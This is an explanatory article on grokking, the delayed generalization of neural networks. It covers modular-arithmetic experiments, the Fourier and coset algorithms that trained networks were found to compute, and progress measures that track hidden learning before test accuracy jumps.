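# Grokking: why neural networks can generalize long after they have memorized their training data

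## What is grokking, and how was it discovered?

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when a neural network is trained. The network learns to answer its training examples almost perfectly, but for a long time it does little better than guessing on examples it has not seen. Then, with no change to the data or the training procedure, its accuracy on the unseen examples climbs, often to 100%. Researchers at OpenAI named the pattern in January 2022 in a paper about very small networks and very small arithmetic problems. The literature has grown quickly since then. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) found 241 articles that cited the OpenAI paper and used the word "grokking" in their title or abstract.

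### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. In the tasks that matter here, the network has to pick one answer from a fixed list, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 96. It gives every possible answer a raw score, called a logit, and a formula called softmax turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

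Researchers then measure the network's accuracy and loss. Accuracy is the share of examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit. Loss is a penalty that also takes confidence into account. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log p_{\text{correct}}$ over the examples. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 answers has a loss of $\log 97$, or about 4.6, and is right about 1% of the time. A network that puts nearly all its probability on wrong answers has a much higher loss, so loss can rise a lot while accuracy stays at chance.

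Training starts from random weights and improves them by gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a small distance the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. A step can use the whole training set (a "full batch") or a small random sample of it. One pass through the training set is an epoch. Many grokking experiments use Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

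The loss in this formula covers only the training set. Researchers hold back the other examples as a test set (some papers call it a validation set) and never use it to adjust the weights. A network with enough weights can fit the training set by memorizing it, in effect storing a lookup table. This memorizing solution is accurate on the training examples but poor on others, while a generalizing solution is accurate on both. Either solution can bring the training loss close to zero.

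Two more terms come up constantly. The weight norm is the overall size of the weights, $\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. Weight decay is an extra term in the update that pulls every weight slightly toward zero:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w) - \eta \lambda w$$

With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 1, both common in this field, weight decay shrinks every weight by 0.1% at each step. If the gradient of the training loss doesn't counteract this, a weight shrinks to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Weight decay is the most common kind of regularization, the general name for techniques that discourage memorizing. AdamW is Adam with this form of weight decay.

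### A table with missing entries

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) took an operation on two symbols, wrote out the full table of results, trained a network on part of the table and tested it on the rest. They compared the task to solving a Sudoku puzzle.

Their best-known case is division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12. Dividing $x$ by $y$ means finding the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which wraps around to 1. There are 97 choices for $x$ and 96 for $y$, which can't be zero, so there are 9,312 equations.

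The network receives each equation as a row of symbols and has to predict the last one, the answer. Nothing marks the symbols as numbers, so the symbol for 49 is no more related to the symbol for 50 than to the symbol for 3, and the network has to learn any structure from the equations. Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 97 is therefore the same task for the network as adding numbers modulo 96, because relabeling the symbols turns one into the other. Division and subtraction are equivalent in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that networks needed about the same amount of data for both.

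They tried a dozen operations in all, including polynomials and the composition of permutations. On one of them, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, no network generalized within the allotted number of steps, even when trained on 95% of the table.

The network was a small version of the transformer, the architecture behind large language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. Half the division table is 4,656 equations, so the network had about 86 weights per training equation, more than enough to memorize them. In a separate experiment, networks still reached 100% training accuracy after the team replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with answers to other equations.

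### The division run

When a network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97, its training accuracy was near perfect before step 1,000. Its test accuracy barely rose until step 100,000 and was near perfect only close to step 1,000,000. The test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall, so for most of the time that test accuracy barely changed, the network was becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

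This run used plain Adam, with no weight decay. Power and colleagues say in their appendix that they chose this setting, along with a budget of a million steps, to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used AdamW with weight decay 1 and a budget of 100,000 steps. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) summarizes the original work as a transformer trained with weight decay on modular addition, which does not fit the run in the famous plot. Several of the leading explanations say that weight decay moves a network from memorizing to generalizing, but something else must account for that change in this run.

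Power and colleagues also reported that the long delay was typical only when the training set was close to the minimum size the network needed to generalize. With more data, training and test accuracy rose closer together in time.

### The standard setup: addition modulo 113

A second experiment has become at least as important, because so much later work builds on it. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted a network simple enough that they could work out from its weights what it was computing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs as the training set. The optimizer was AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Each step used the whole training set, so a step here is the same as an epoch.

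Training accuracy reached 100% early on, but test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%. The same thing happened with all five random starting points that the team plotted. These networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization.

The results of the two best-known experiments conflict on whether grokking needs weight decay. The experiments also differ in task, depth, training fraction and training length. Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 steps, while the division run lasted a million. A third experiment had an intermediate result. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) used a two-layer network instead of a transformer, and full-batch gradient descent instead of Adam. They trained the network on addition modulo 97 with a very small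 weight decay of 0.0001. It fit the training set within a million steps, while its test accuracy was still close to chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after roughly ten times as many steps. Without weight decay, the network still generalized perfectly eventually, but the rise in test accuracy was no longer sharp.

### An accident and a name

Researchers discovered grokking by accident, and accounts of how it happened differ in detail but are compatible. In Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, Alethea Power, who led the team, says that a colleague went on vacation and forgot to stop a training run. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards left experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours.

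The word "grok" comes from Robert Heinlein's 1961 novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* explains that it means understanding something so deeply that one merges with it. The OpenAI team measured accuracy on the missing entries of a table, but to learn whether a network has found anything that deserves to be called understanding, researchers have to look inside it.

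### Why it surprised people

Standard practice is to stop training when the test loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling. This pattern is a sign of overfitting, where a model fits its training examples at the expense of new ones. Following that rule strictly would have ended the division run at around step 100, but the model needed about ten thousand times as many steps to generalize.

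The timing is also hard to reconcile with how gradient descent works. Once the training loss is close to zero, its gradient is also close to zero and barely changes the weights. Bertolotti and Cazzola treat this as the central puzzle, asking what drives the change if the training loss does not. Hattie Zhou, a researcher at the University of Montreal and Apple who was not involved in the work, raised a practical worry in MIT Technology Review, asking whether anyone can be confident that a model has stopped learning.

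Researchers observed something very like grokking before it had a name. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chizat and Bach (2020) trained a wide network to sort points on a plane into two classes, starting from unusually large random weights. At first the network behaved almost like a simpler model whose internal features are fixed from the start, and it approached the best classifier available to such a model. With further training it moved to a different classifier, of a kind that generalized better in their experiments on data with many more dimensions. Boursier and colleagues cite this as a clear early case of delayed generalization. However, Chizat and Bach's demonstration followed the shape of the boundary between the classes and did not include the flat-then-rising accuracy curve that later drew attention to grokking.

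### The rival explanations

Power and colleagues offered only a conjecture: that noise in training pushes the weights toward "flat" regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. In a preliminary test on permutations, they trained many networks until about half had generalized, and found that the networks in sharper regions tended to have lower test accuracy (a rank correlation of about −0.8). This is suggestive, but it leaves open whether flatness causes generalization or merely comes with it. Other researchers have since proposed quite different accounts:

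- Beren Millidge (2022) suggested a random walk, in which noise moves the weights around among solutions that fit the training set until they happen upon one that generalizes.
- According to *Omnigrok* (2023), a network that starts with large weights quickly lands on a nearby memorizing solution, and the delay is the time that weight decay needs to shrink the weights to a size at which solutions generalize.
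- Nanda and colleagues, and later Varma and colleagues (2023), argued that a memorizing and a generalizing solution compete inside the network, and that weight decay favors the generalizing one because it does the same job with smaller weights.
- Kumar and colleagues, like Lyu and colleagues, described a late switch: the network first fits the data with its internal features almost as they were at the start, and only much later learns features that suit the task.
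- Thilak and colleagues (2022) pointed to instability in the optimizer, where the last layer's weights grow rapidly, the loss spikes, and the jolt throws the weights into a new region that may generalize better.
- Prieto and colleagues (2025) drew attention to rounding errors, which can make the computed loss exactly zero when logits grow very large, so that learning stalls.
- Levi and colleagues (2023) analyzed a simple linear model and concluded that the test loss just falls more slowly than the training loss, with no change of strategy along the way.

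The random walk explanation has the most evidence against it. Barak and colleagues (2022) tested it on another small problem, in which a network must learn whether a few hidden input positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If success depended on luck, some starting points or data orderings should have led to much faster learning, but they found none that did. They also found a quantity that improved steadily while performance looked flat.

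The remaining accounts overlap. For example, the proof by Lyu and colleagues combines large initial weights, slow weight decay and a late switch of features. Perhaps no single account covers every case. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) still treats the cause of the delay as an open question and warns that similar-looking learning curves can have different causes. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) proved that the full sequence of early fit, long delay and eventual generalization can occur even in a classical linear model, and that the choice of training settings can lengthen or remove the delay. They conclude that grokking comes from specific training conditions rather than an inherent failing of deep learning.

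## What does a network that has grokked modular addition compute?

The one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 adds numbers by adding angles. If a dial with 113 marks starts at 0, turning it by $a$ marks and then by $b$ marks leaves it at $a+b$, wrapping around at 113. The network does the equivalent on several dials at once, each turning a different number of marks per unit, and picks the answer that best fits all of them. It learned this procedure during training, and Nanda and colleagues worked it out from the weights afterward.

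### The algorithm, step by step

The network receives $a$, $b$ and an equals sign as input. An embedding table turns each of these three symbols into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then moves information about $a$ and $b$ to the position of the equals sign. Each neuron in a layer of 512 then takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise (a rule called ReLU). A final matrix converts the neurons' outputs into the 113 logits.

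In the trained network, the embedding table places every number on a few circles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ becomes the point

$$(\cos w_k a,\ \sin w_k a), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

so that moving from one number to the next turns the point by $k/113$ of a full circle. The main network in the paper used five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, each step is about 45 degrees.

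The middle layers then add the angles, using two identities from school trigonometry that hold for any angles $A$ and $B$:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$
$$\sin(A+B) = \cos A \sin B + \sin A \cos B$$

With $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$, the results are the coordinates of the point for $a+b$ on the same circle. The identities need products, which a layer that only takes weighted sums can't form. Attention can form them because it multiplies the information from each position by an attention weight, and in this network the attention weights are themselves waves in $a$ and $b$. Two of the four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) form products this way. The other two seem only to make the embedded waves larger.

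The last step scores every candidate answer $c$. The final matrix holds the values of $\cos w_k c$ and $\sin w_k c$, and a third identity combines them with the results so far:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

The coefficients $\alpha_k$ set how much each frequency counts. If $c$ is correct, $a+b-c$ is 0 or 113, every cosine equals 1, and the waves reinforce one another. For a wrong answer they partly cancel. With all five coefficients set to 1, the scores come out as follows:

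| Frequency | Correct answer | Off by 1 | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

The table also shows why one frequency is not enough. At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a full turn, so an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same two answers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. The best-scoring wrong answer is off by 16. It scores above 0.9 at three of the five frequencies, but its total is still 2.4 below that of the correct answer. The trained network uses larger coefficients, which widen the gap.

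### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues combined curve fitting with ablations because finding waves in the weights would not prove that the network relies on them. In an ablation, researchers delete part of a computation and measure how much worse the network performs.

The embedding has sizable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers make significant use of only five. For 433 of the 512 neurons (85%), a quadratic formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in each neuron's output. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the formulas did not change accuracy and raised the loss by only 3%. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

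The ablations are stronger evidence. Deleting any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, and deleting any other frequency did no harm. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered the test loss by 70%. The parts of the logits that the explanation leaves out are therefore mostly noise, and the network does better without them. (Tracked during training, these two kinds of deletion become the progress measures called excluded loss and restricted loss.)

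Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed. Removing a network's key frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, which is higher than the 4.7 it would get by assigning equal probability to every answer.

The cosine formula fits some other networks less well. One network trained on 80% of the table used two key frequencies, and the formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits, although its test accuracy was above 99.95%. Networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, did not have embeddings concentrated on a few frequencies. In a later comment on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the blog post that preceded the paper, Nanda wrote that some details of even the modular addition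 model remained unexplained. Nanda also thought people overrated the result as a guide to real language models, since its techniques are so specific to modular addition.

### A solution written down in advance

Attention is not essential to the Fourier solution. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a plain two-layer network whose neurons square their input, and gave a formula for weights that solve the task. Each neuron has one frequency $k$ and three phases, which are shifts along the wave. Its weights are $\cos(w_k a + \varphi_1)$ for the first number, $\cos(w_k b + \varphi_2)$ for the second and $\cos(w_k c + \varphi_3)$ for each answer. Squaring the sum of the first two waves produces their product, and

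$$2\cos A \cos B = \cos(A+B) + \cos(A-B)$$

The useful term is the one in $A+B$, which is a wave in $a+b$. If $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3$, every neuron contributes $\cos w_k(a+b-c)$ with the same sign, and these contributions add up to a peak at the correct answer. The unwanted terms still have random phases, so they roughly cancel across many neurons. Accuracy therefore improves as the network gets wider.

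Training produces nearly the same weights. Gromov's networks grokked with both plain gradient descent and AdamW, and in both cases the learned phases nearly satisfied the condition, canceling the unwanted terms better than random phases do. Unlike the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, these networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay or any other regularization.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains both the cancellation and the choice of frequencies in more detail. He and colleagues studied a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, mostly training it on the whole table to make the weights easier to interpret. Each neuron alone gives a noisy signal, but neurons that share a frequency have phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel much as individual mistakes do in a majority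 vote. Each neuron starts with a mix of frequencies, and which one comes to dominate depends on its random starting weights. He and colleagues proved, in a simplified version of the network, that the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases outgrows the rest. This would explain why each of the five networks that Nanda and colleagues examined had its own set of key frequencies.

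Similar features appear in other settings. *Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, shows a neuron whose inputs match Gromov's formula almost perfectly at frequency 11. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that grokked addition on pictures of numbers. This model also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

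### Why training favors waves

A network could fit the addition table in many ways that don't use waves. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived an explanation for why networks use waves from the margin, which is the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one on the example where that gap is smallest. Making all the weights larger trivially widens the gap, so margins have to be compared with the size of the weights held fixed. Wei and colleagues (2019) had already connected the margin to training by proving that, as regularization becomes very weak, the weights that minimize the regularized loss approach the largest possible margin.

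Morwani and colleagues then worked out what the largest-margin network looks like for modular addition. If the network has one layer of squaring neurons and a width of at least $4(p-1)$, every neuron in the largest-margin network has a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. For $p = 113$, this means at least 448 neurons covering all 56 frequencies. They also constructed weights that fit the whole table without this structure, but with a smaller margin.

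A neuron's average contribution to the gap is largest when it uses a single frequency. This contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term multiplies three wave strengths, one for each input and one for the output. If the neuron divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ and each product by a factor of $2\sqrt{2}$, so the two products together come to only 71% of what a single frequency gives. The terms are largest when the phases satisfy Gromov's condition.

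Using every frequency helps because all wrong answers then get the same score. With all 56 cosines weighted equally, the correct answer scores 56 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5. With only the five key frequencies from the worked example, the correct answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

The theorem assumes training on the complete table, so it doesn't address generalization to missing entries or why that generalization is delayed. It describes the best possible weights, which gradient descent may not reach. It also measures the size of the weights with an unusual norm, not the one that ordinary weight decay shrinks, though Morwani and colleagues found similar single-frequency neurons in a ReLU network with the ordinary norm. The clearest mismatch is that the transformers used only a handful of frequencies, while the theorem calls for all of them.

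### Clocks and pizzas

Networks with circular embeddings add the angles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the "clock". They found a second algorithm, the "pizza", in transformers whose attention weights they had fixed at a constant.

A pizza network averages the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The midpoint between the points for $a$ and $b$ lies on a line through the center of the circle at half the angle of $a+b$. Doubling that angle gives the angle of the sum, and it does so whichever side of the center the midpoint falls on. ReLU neurons can do the doubling approximately, since they can compute absolute values and $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The resulting logits have an extra factor:

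$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \left|\cos \frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

This factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. When $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the center and its direction gives little information about the answer. A pizza network should therefore be less confident for some differences $a-b$, while a clock network's confidence should not depend on the difference.

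Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 59. When they isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network got 33% of sums right, and its errors were concentrated at particular differences between the two inputs. With three circles, it got 91% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others.

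The algorithm a network learned depended largely on the strength of its attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention from constant to fully learned, networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the clock algorithm, which the researchers think is because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than it helps attention.

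Many of the networks fit neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. To count as circular, an embedding's main components had to match pure waves to 99.5%, so some of the excluded networks may have used slightly distorted circles. Even so, there is less reason to assume that deeper networks use the clean algorithm.

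### From addition to other groups

Modular addition is one example of a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, combined by doing one after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn every finite group by the same method.

Their account uses representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(a)\rho(b)\rho(c)^{-1}$. The trace is largest when this product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is correct. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations by $w_k a$, and the trace is $2\cos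 w_k(a+b-c)$. The Fourier algorithm is therefore a special case in which each key frequency is one representation.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network for $S_5$, only two representations mattered: one that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, and a larger one called the standard representation. The traces of these two explained 85% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part cut the test loss by 70%. But the choice of representations varied from run to run. The researchers concluded that networks share a family of solutions, but that studying one network doesn't reveal which members another will use.

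Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached a different explanation. They found that almost every neuron's input took only a few distinct values, and that these values sorted the rearrangements into cosets, the equal-sized blocks that a subgroup divides the group into. One such block contains all the rearrangements that put object 1 in place 5. A neuron for this block adds a value that depends on $a$ to one that depends on $b$, and the two cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement puts object 1 in place 5. With 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify every element of $S_5$ without multiplying matrices.

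The two accounts are hard to distinguish using only the logits. The number of objects that two rearrangements put in the same place equals the trace of the standard representation plus one, so a network that scored candidates by counting matches would have logits that fit the first account well. The accounts disagree about how the neurons produce those logits, and the neurons' discrete values favor the coset account. Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning, because two teams had studied the same model on a task that mathematicians understand completely and had reached different conclusions.

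### One algorithm or several?

In 2025, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clocks, pizzas and plain networks all carry out the same procedure when described more abstractly. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you recover a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it has to be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number in that range lies in both cosets.

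A prime such as 113 has no factors other than 1 and itself, so exact cosets don't help. McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. A neuron is active only when the answer lies in its approximate coset, and combining several frequencies identifies the answer. McCracken and colleagues confirmed that first-layer neurons behave this way in networks of one to four layers, with and without attention.

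McCracken and colleagues also proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies at least an 87% chance that five randomly chosen frequencies put the correct answer more than 0.5 ahead of every wrong one. This helps explain the mismatch with the margin theorem, since using every frequency gives the best margin but a few already give a workable one. In their experiments, one-layer networks without a trainable embedding used about half as many frequencies as the modulus, as the theorem predicts. Adding an embedding or another layer cut the number to a handful, and they say they don't know why.

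This unification ignores the details that distinguish a clock from a pizza, so it doesn't contradict the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured. Its extension to all groups is still a conjecture. McCracken and colleagues tested modular addition, relied on Stander and colleagues' results for rearrangements, and left the groups in between for later work.

Multiplication seemed to be an exception at first, because Furuta and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies rather than a sparse set. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this to the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. The discrete logarithm turns multiplication into addition by relabeling each number with an exponent. Modulo 113, every number $a$ from 1 to 112 can be written as $3^\alpha$, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents modulo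 112.

Nguyen trained Nanda and colleagues' transformer on multiplication with the same settings, and it grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. None of its 512 neurons followed a single frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 (97%) did with the numbers sorted by exponent. In that sorted order, the embedding had four key frequencies: 2, 8, 47 and 56. Frequency 56 is half of 112, so its wave alternates between two values and separates even exponents from odd ones. These two groups are exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues found networks tend to use when the modulus has factors.

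Networks for ten primes between 59 and 113 all had sparse patterns of this kind, with four to seven key frequencies. For the prime 113, the pattern appeared with about 80% of random starting points. Nguyen's evidence comes from fits to the weights and neuron activity, and doesn't include the kind of ablations that made the case for addition strong.

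## What changes inside the network before test accuracy rises?

The blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022), which Beren Millidge described as mostly speculative, suggests that grokking is a random walk. If so, the network makes no steady progress while its test accuracy is flat.

Millidge pictured all the weight settings that fit the training set as one connected surface. Training first brings the weights to an arbitrary point on this surface, usually a memorizing solution. The gradient there is close to zero, so only noise from the random sampling of training examples still moves the weights. They drift across the surface and eventually reach a part that generalizes.

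That didn't explain why the weights should stay there. In *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023), Millidge suggested that noise makes the weights spend more time in flat regions. The noise repeatedly pushes the weights off the surface, and the next steps bring them back. Where the loss curves steeply, they land farther from where they started, so they leave steep regions sooner than flat ones. Flat regions also have a much larger volume. If flat solutions tend to generalize, the weights would tend to drift toward solutions that generalize.

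Sampling noise can't be essential to grokking. Nanda and colleagues removed it by using the whole training set at every step, and their networks still grokked. Boursier and colleagues showed that, with small weight decay, the weights move slowly along a definite path toward a smaller norm after the network fits the training data.

### Hidden progress on a parity problem

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested the random-search idea by training networks on sparse parity. Each input is a list of $n$ values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of $k$ of them. The network has to learn which $k$ positions matter. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 19,600 possible triples, and a guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than a guess with none. Accuracy typically stays near chance for a long time and then rises quickly.

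None of a million runs succeeded almost immediately, as some would have if training were a random search. Runs with the same starting weights but different data finished at similar times, so the starting weights largely set the timing. Beyond a certain width, making the networks wider stopped speeding them up. A random search should keep getting faster in proportion to width, because a wider network can search more possibilities at once.

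Barak and colleagues found that the gradient contains a weak signal from the start. For a single neuron whose weights all start at 1, they calculated that the average gradient is slightly larger for the positions that matter than for the others, by an amount of order $n^{-(k-1)/2}$, or $1/n$ when $k = 3$. Each step therefore moves the relevant weights a little farther than the rest, and these small differences add up. In a simplified network, they proved that the error rate stays at or above 49% for almost all of training, then falls quickly.

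"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning: SGD Learns Parities Near the Computational Limit" introduced the term "progress measure" for a quantity that depends on the network's current state and predicts how much longer it must train to learn the task. One such measure in the paper was the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while accuracy was flat.

Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so the networks had nothing to memorize and the plateau was not grokking. Networks trained on a small fixed sample with weight decay did grok, but the detailed evidence against random search comes from the fresh-data runs. That evidence does not count against a directed drift like the one in Millidge's addendum.

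### Two measures from the finished circuit

Nanda and colleagues knew that the finished network used five key frequencies to do modular addition. This let them look for hidden progress by going back through training and measuring how much the network relied on those frequencies at each stage.

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the key frequencies. The researchers write the logits as a sum of waves in $a$ and $b$, delete everything except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies, and calculate the loss. If it is low, the Fourier circuit works, whatever else the network contains.
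- **Excluded loss** removes the key frequencies and keeps the rest, and the researchers calculate it on the training data. Memorized answers should be a mixture of all frequencies, so deleting five of them does little damage. If excluded loss is high, the network needs the Fourier circuit even for examples it once answered from memory.

In the main run, the two measures divide training into three phases:

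| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | High and flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

Training loss is flat during circuit formation, so the ordinary curves don't show that the network is changing. But excluded loss rises, which means that the network is gradually switching to a different way of answering the same training examples.

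Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because the network adds the outputs of the Fourier circuit and the leftover memorization. In an invented example, suppose that for an unseen pair of numbers, the Fourier circuit puts the correct answer 6 logits ahead of some wrong answer, while memorization puts the wrong answer 10 ahead. The wrong answer then leads by 4. As weight decay shrinks the memorized part, the network keeps getting this pair wrong until that part falls below 6. Measurements fit this explanation. Restricted loss, which is computed after deleting the frequencies the circuit doesn't use, falls before test loss does, so the circuit already partly works by then.

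While the Fourier circuit is too weak to fit the training set alone, removing the memorized answers would raise the training loss, so the gradient counteracts weight decay and preserves them. Once the circuit is complete, the memorized answers only add to the weight norm, and weight decay removes them. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which Nanda and colleagues took as evidence that weight decay drives both phases.

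Both measures depend on a network's key frequencies, which researchers can identify only after it has grokked. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* by measuring how concentrated the weights are, regardless of which frequencies the network uses. Their Fourier frequency density is the share of wave components that are more than half as large as the biggest one. Their Fourier coefficient ratio divides the smaller of the sine and cosine parts at each frequency by the larger, then averages the results. The density falls as networks grok addition, while the ratio is the better indicator for multiplication. Researchers still have to know that the task involves waves and which measure suits it.

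### Measures that change with the jump

Compression offers a more general approach, since a lookup table should take more information to describe than a rule. The Kolmogorov complexity of a file is the length of the shortest program that produces it. No method can calculate it in general, but the size of a compressed file gives an upper limit. Compressing a network's weights directly reveals little, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, found: the file size barely changes during training, because random noise in the weights takes up most of the space. They therefore simplified the weights first:

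1. Replace each weight matrix with a simpler one that keeps only its strongest components.
2. Round the remaining numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. Reject the result if the training loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress what is left with the program bzip2, and search for the settings that give the smallest file.

In transformers trained on four arithmetic operations modulo 113, the compressed size of the network peaked during memorization and fell as the network generalized. Without regularization, it stayed high and the networks never generalized. The pattern held for several tolerances but depended on good compression. When rounding was the only compression method, the rise and fall did not appear for addition and subtraction in networks trained with ordinary weight decay.

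DeMoss and colleagues connect compression to generalization with a formula that gives an upper limit on the test error of any network that compresses well enough. For a training set of about 2,550 examples, as in their addition runs, the network must fit in roughly 5,000 bits for the formula to guarantee anything. None of their networks compressed enough for a useful guarantee. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) used a different estimate of complexity and reports that complexity collapsed at the same time as accuracy jumped, in both a 2-layer and a 48-layer model.

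Cheaper measures exist for networks trained on real data. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, starting from unusually large weights, and tracked three quantities:

| Measure | Calculation | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | Share of neuron outputs below a small threshold | Levels off just before test accuracy rises |
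| Absolute weight entropy | $-\sum \lvert w\rvert \log \lvert w\rvert$ over a layer's weights | Steady during overfitting, then drops sharply with generalization |
| Approximate local circuit complexity | Change in the output probabilities after setting a random 10% of a layer's weights to zero | Lower once the network generalizes |

The second measure isn't a true entropy, because the weights don't sum to 1, so it also depends on their size. It still fell in a run where Golechha made the weight norm grow throughout training, so shrinking weights can't fully explain the drop. But the evidence for all three measures is correlational, and Golechha left the obvious test, adding them to the loss, for later work.

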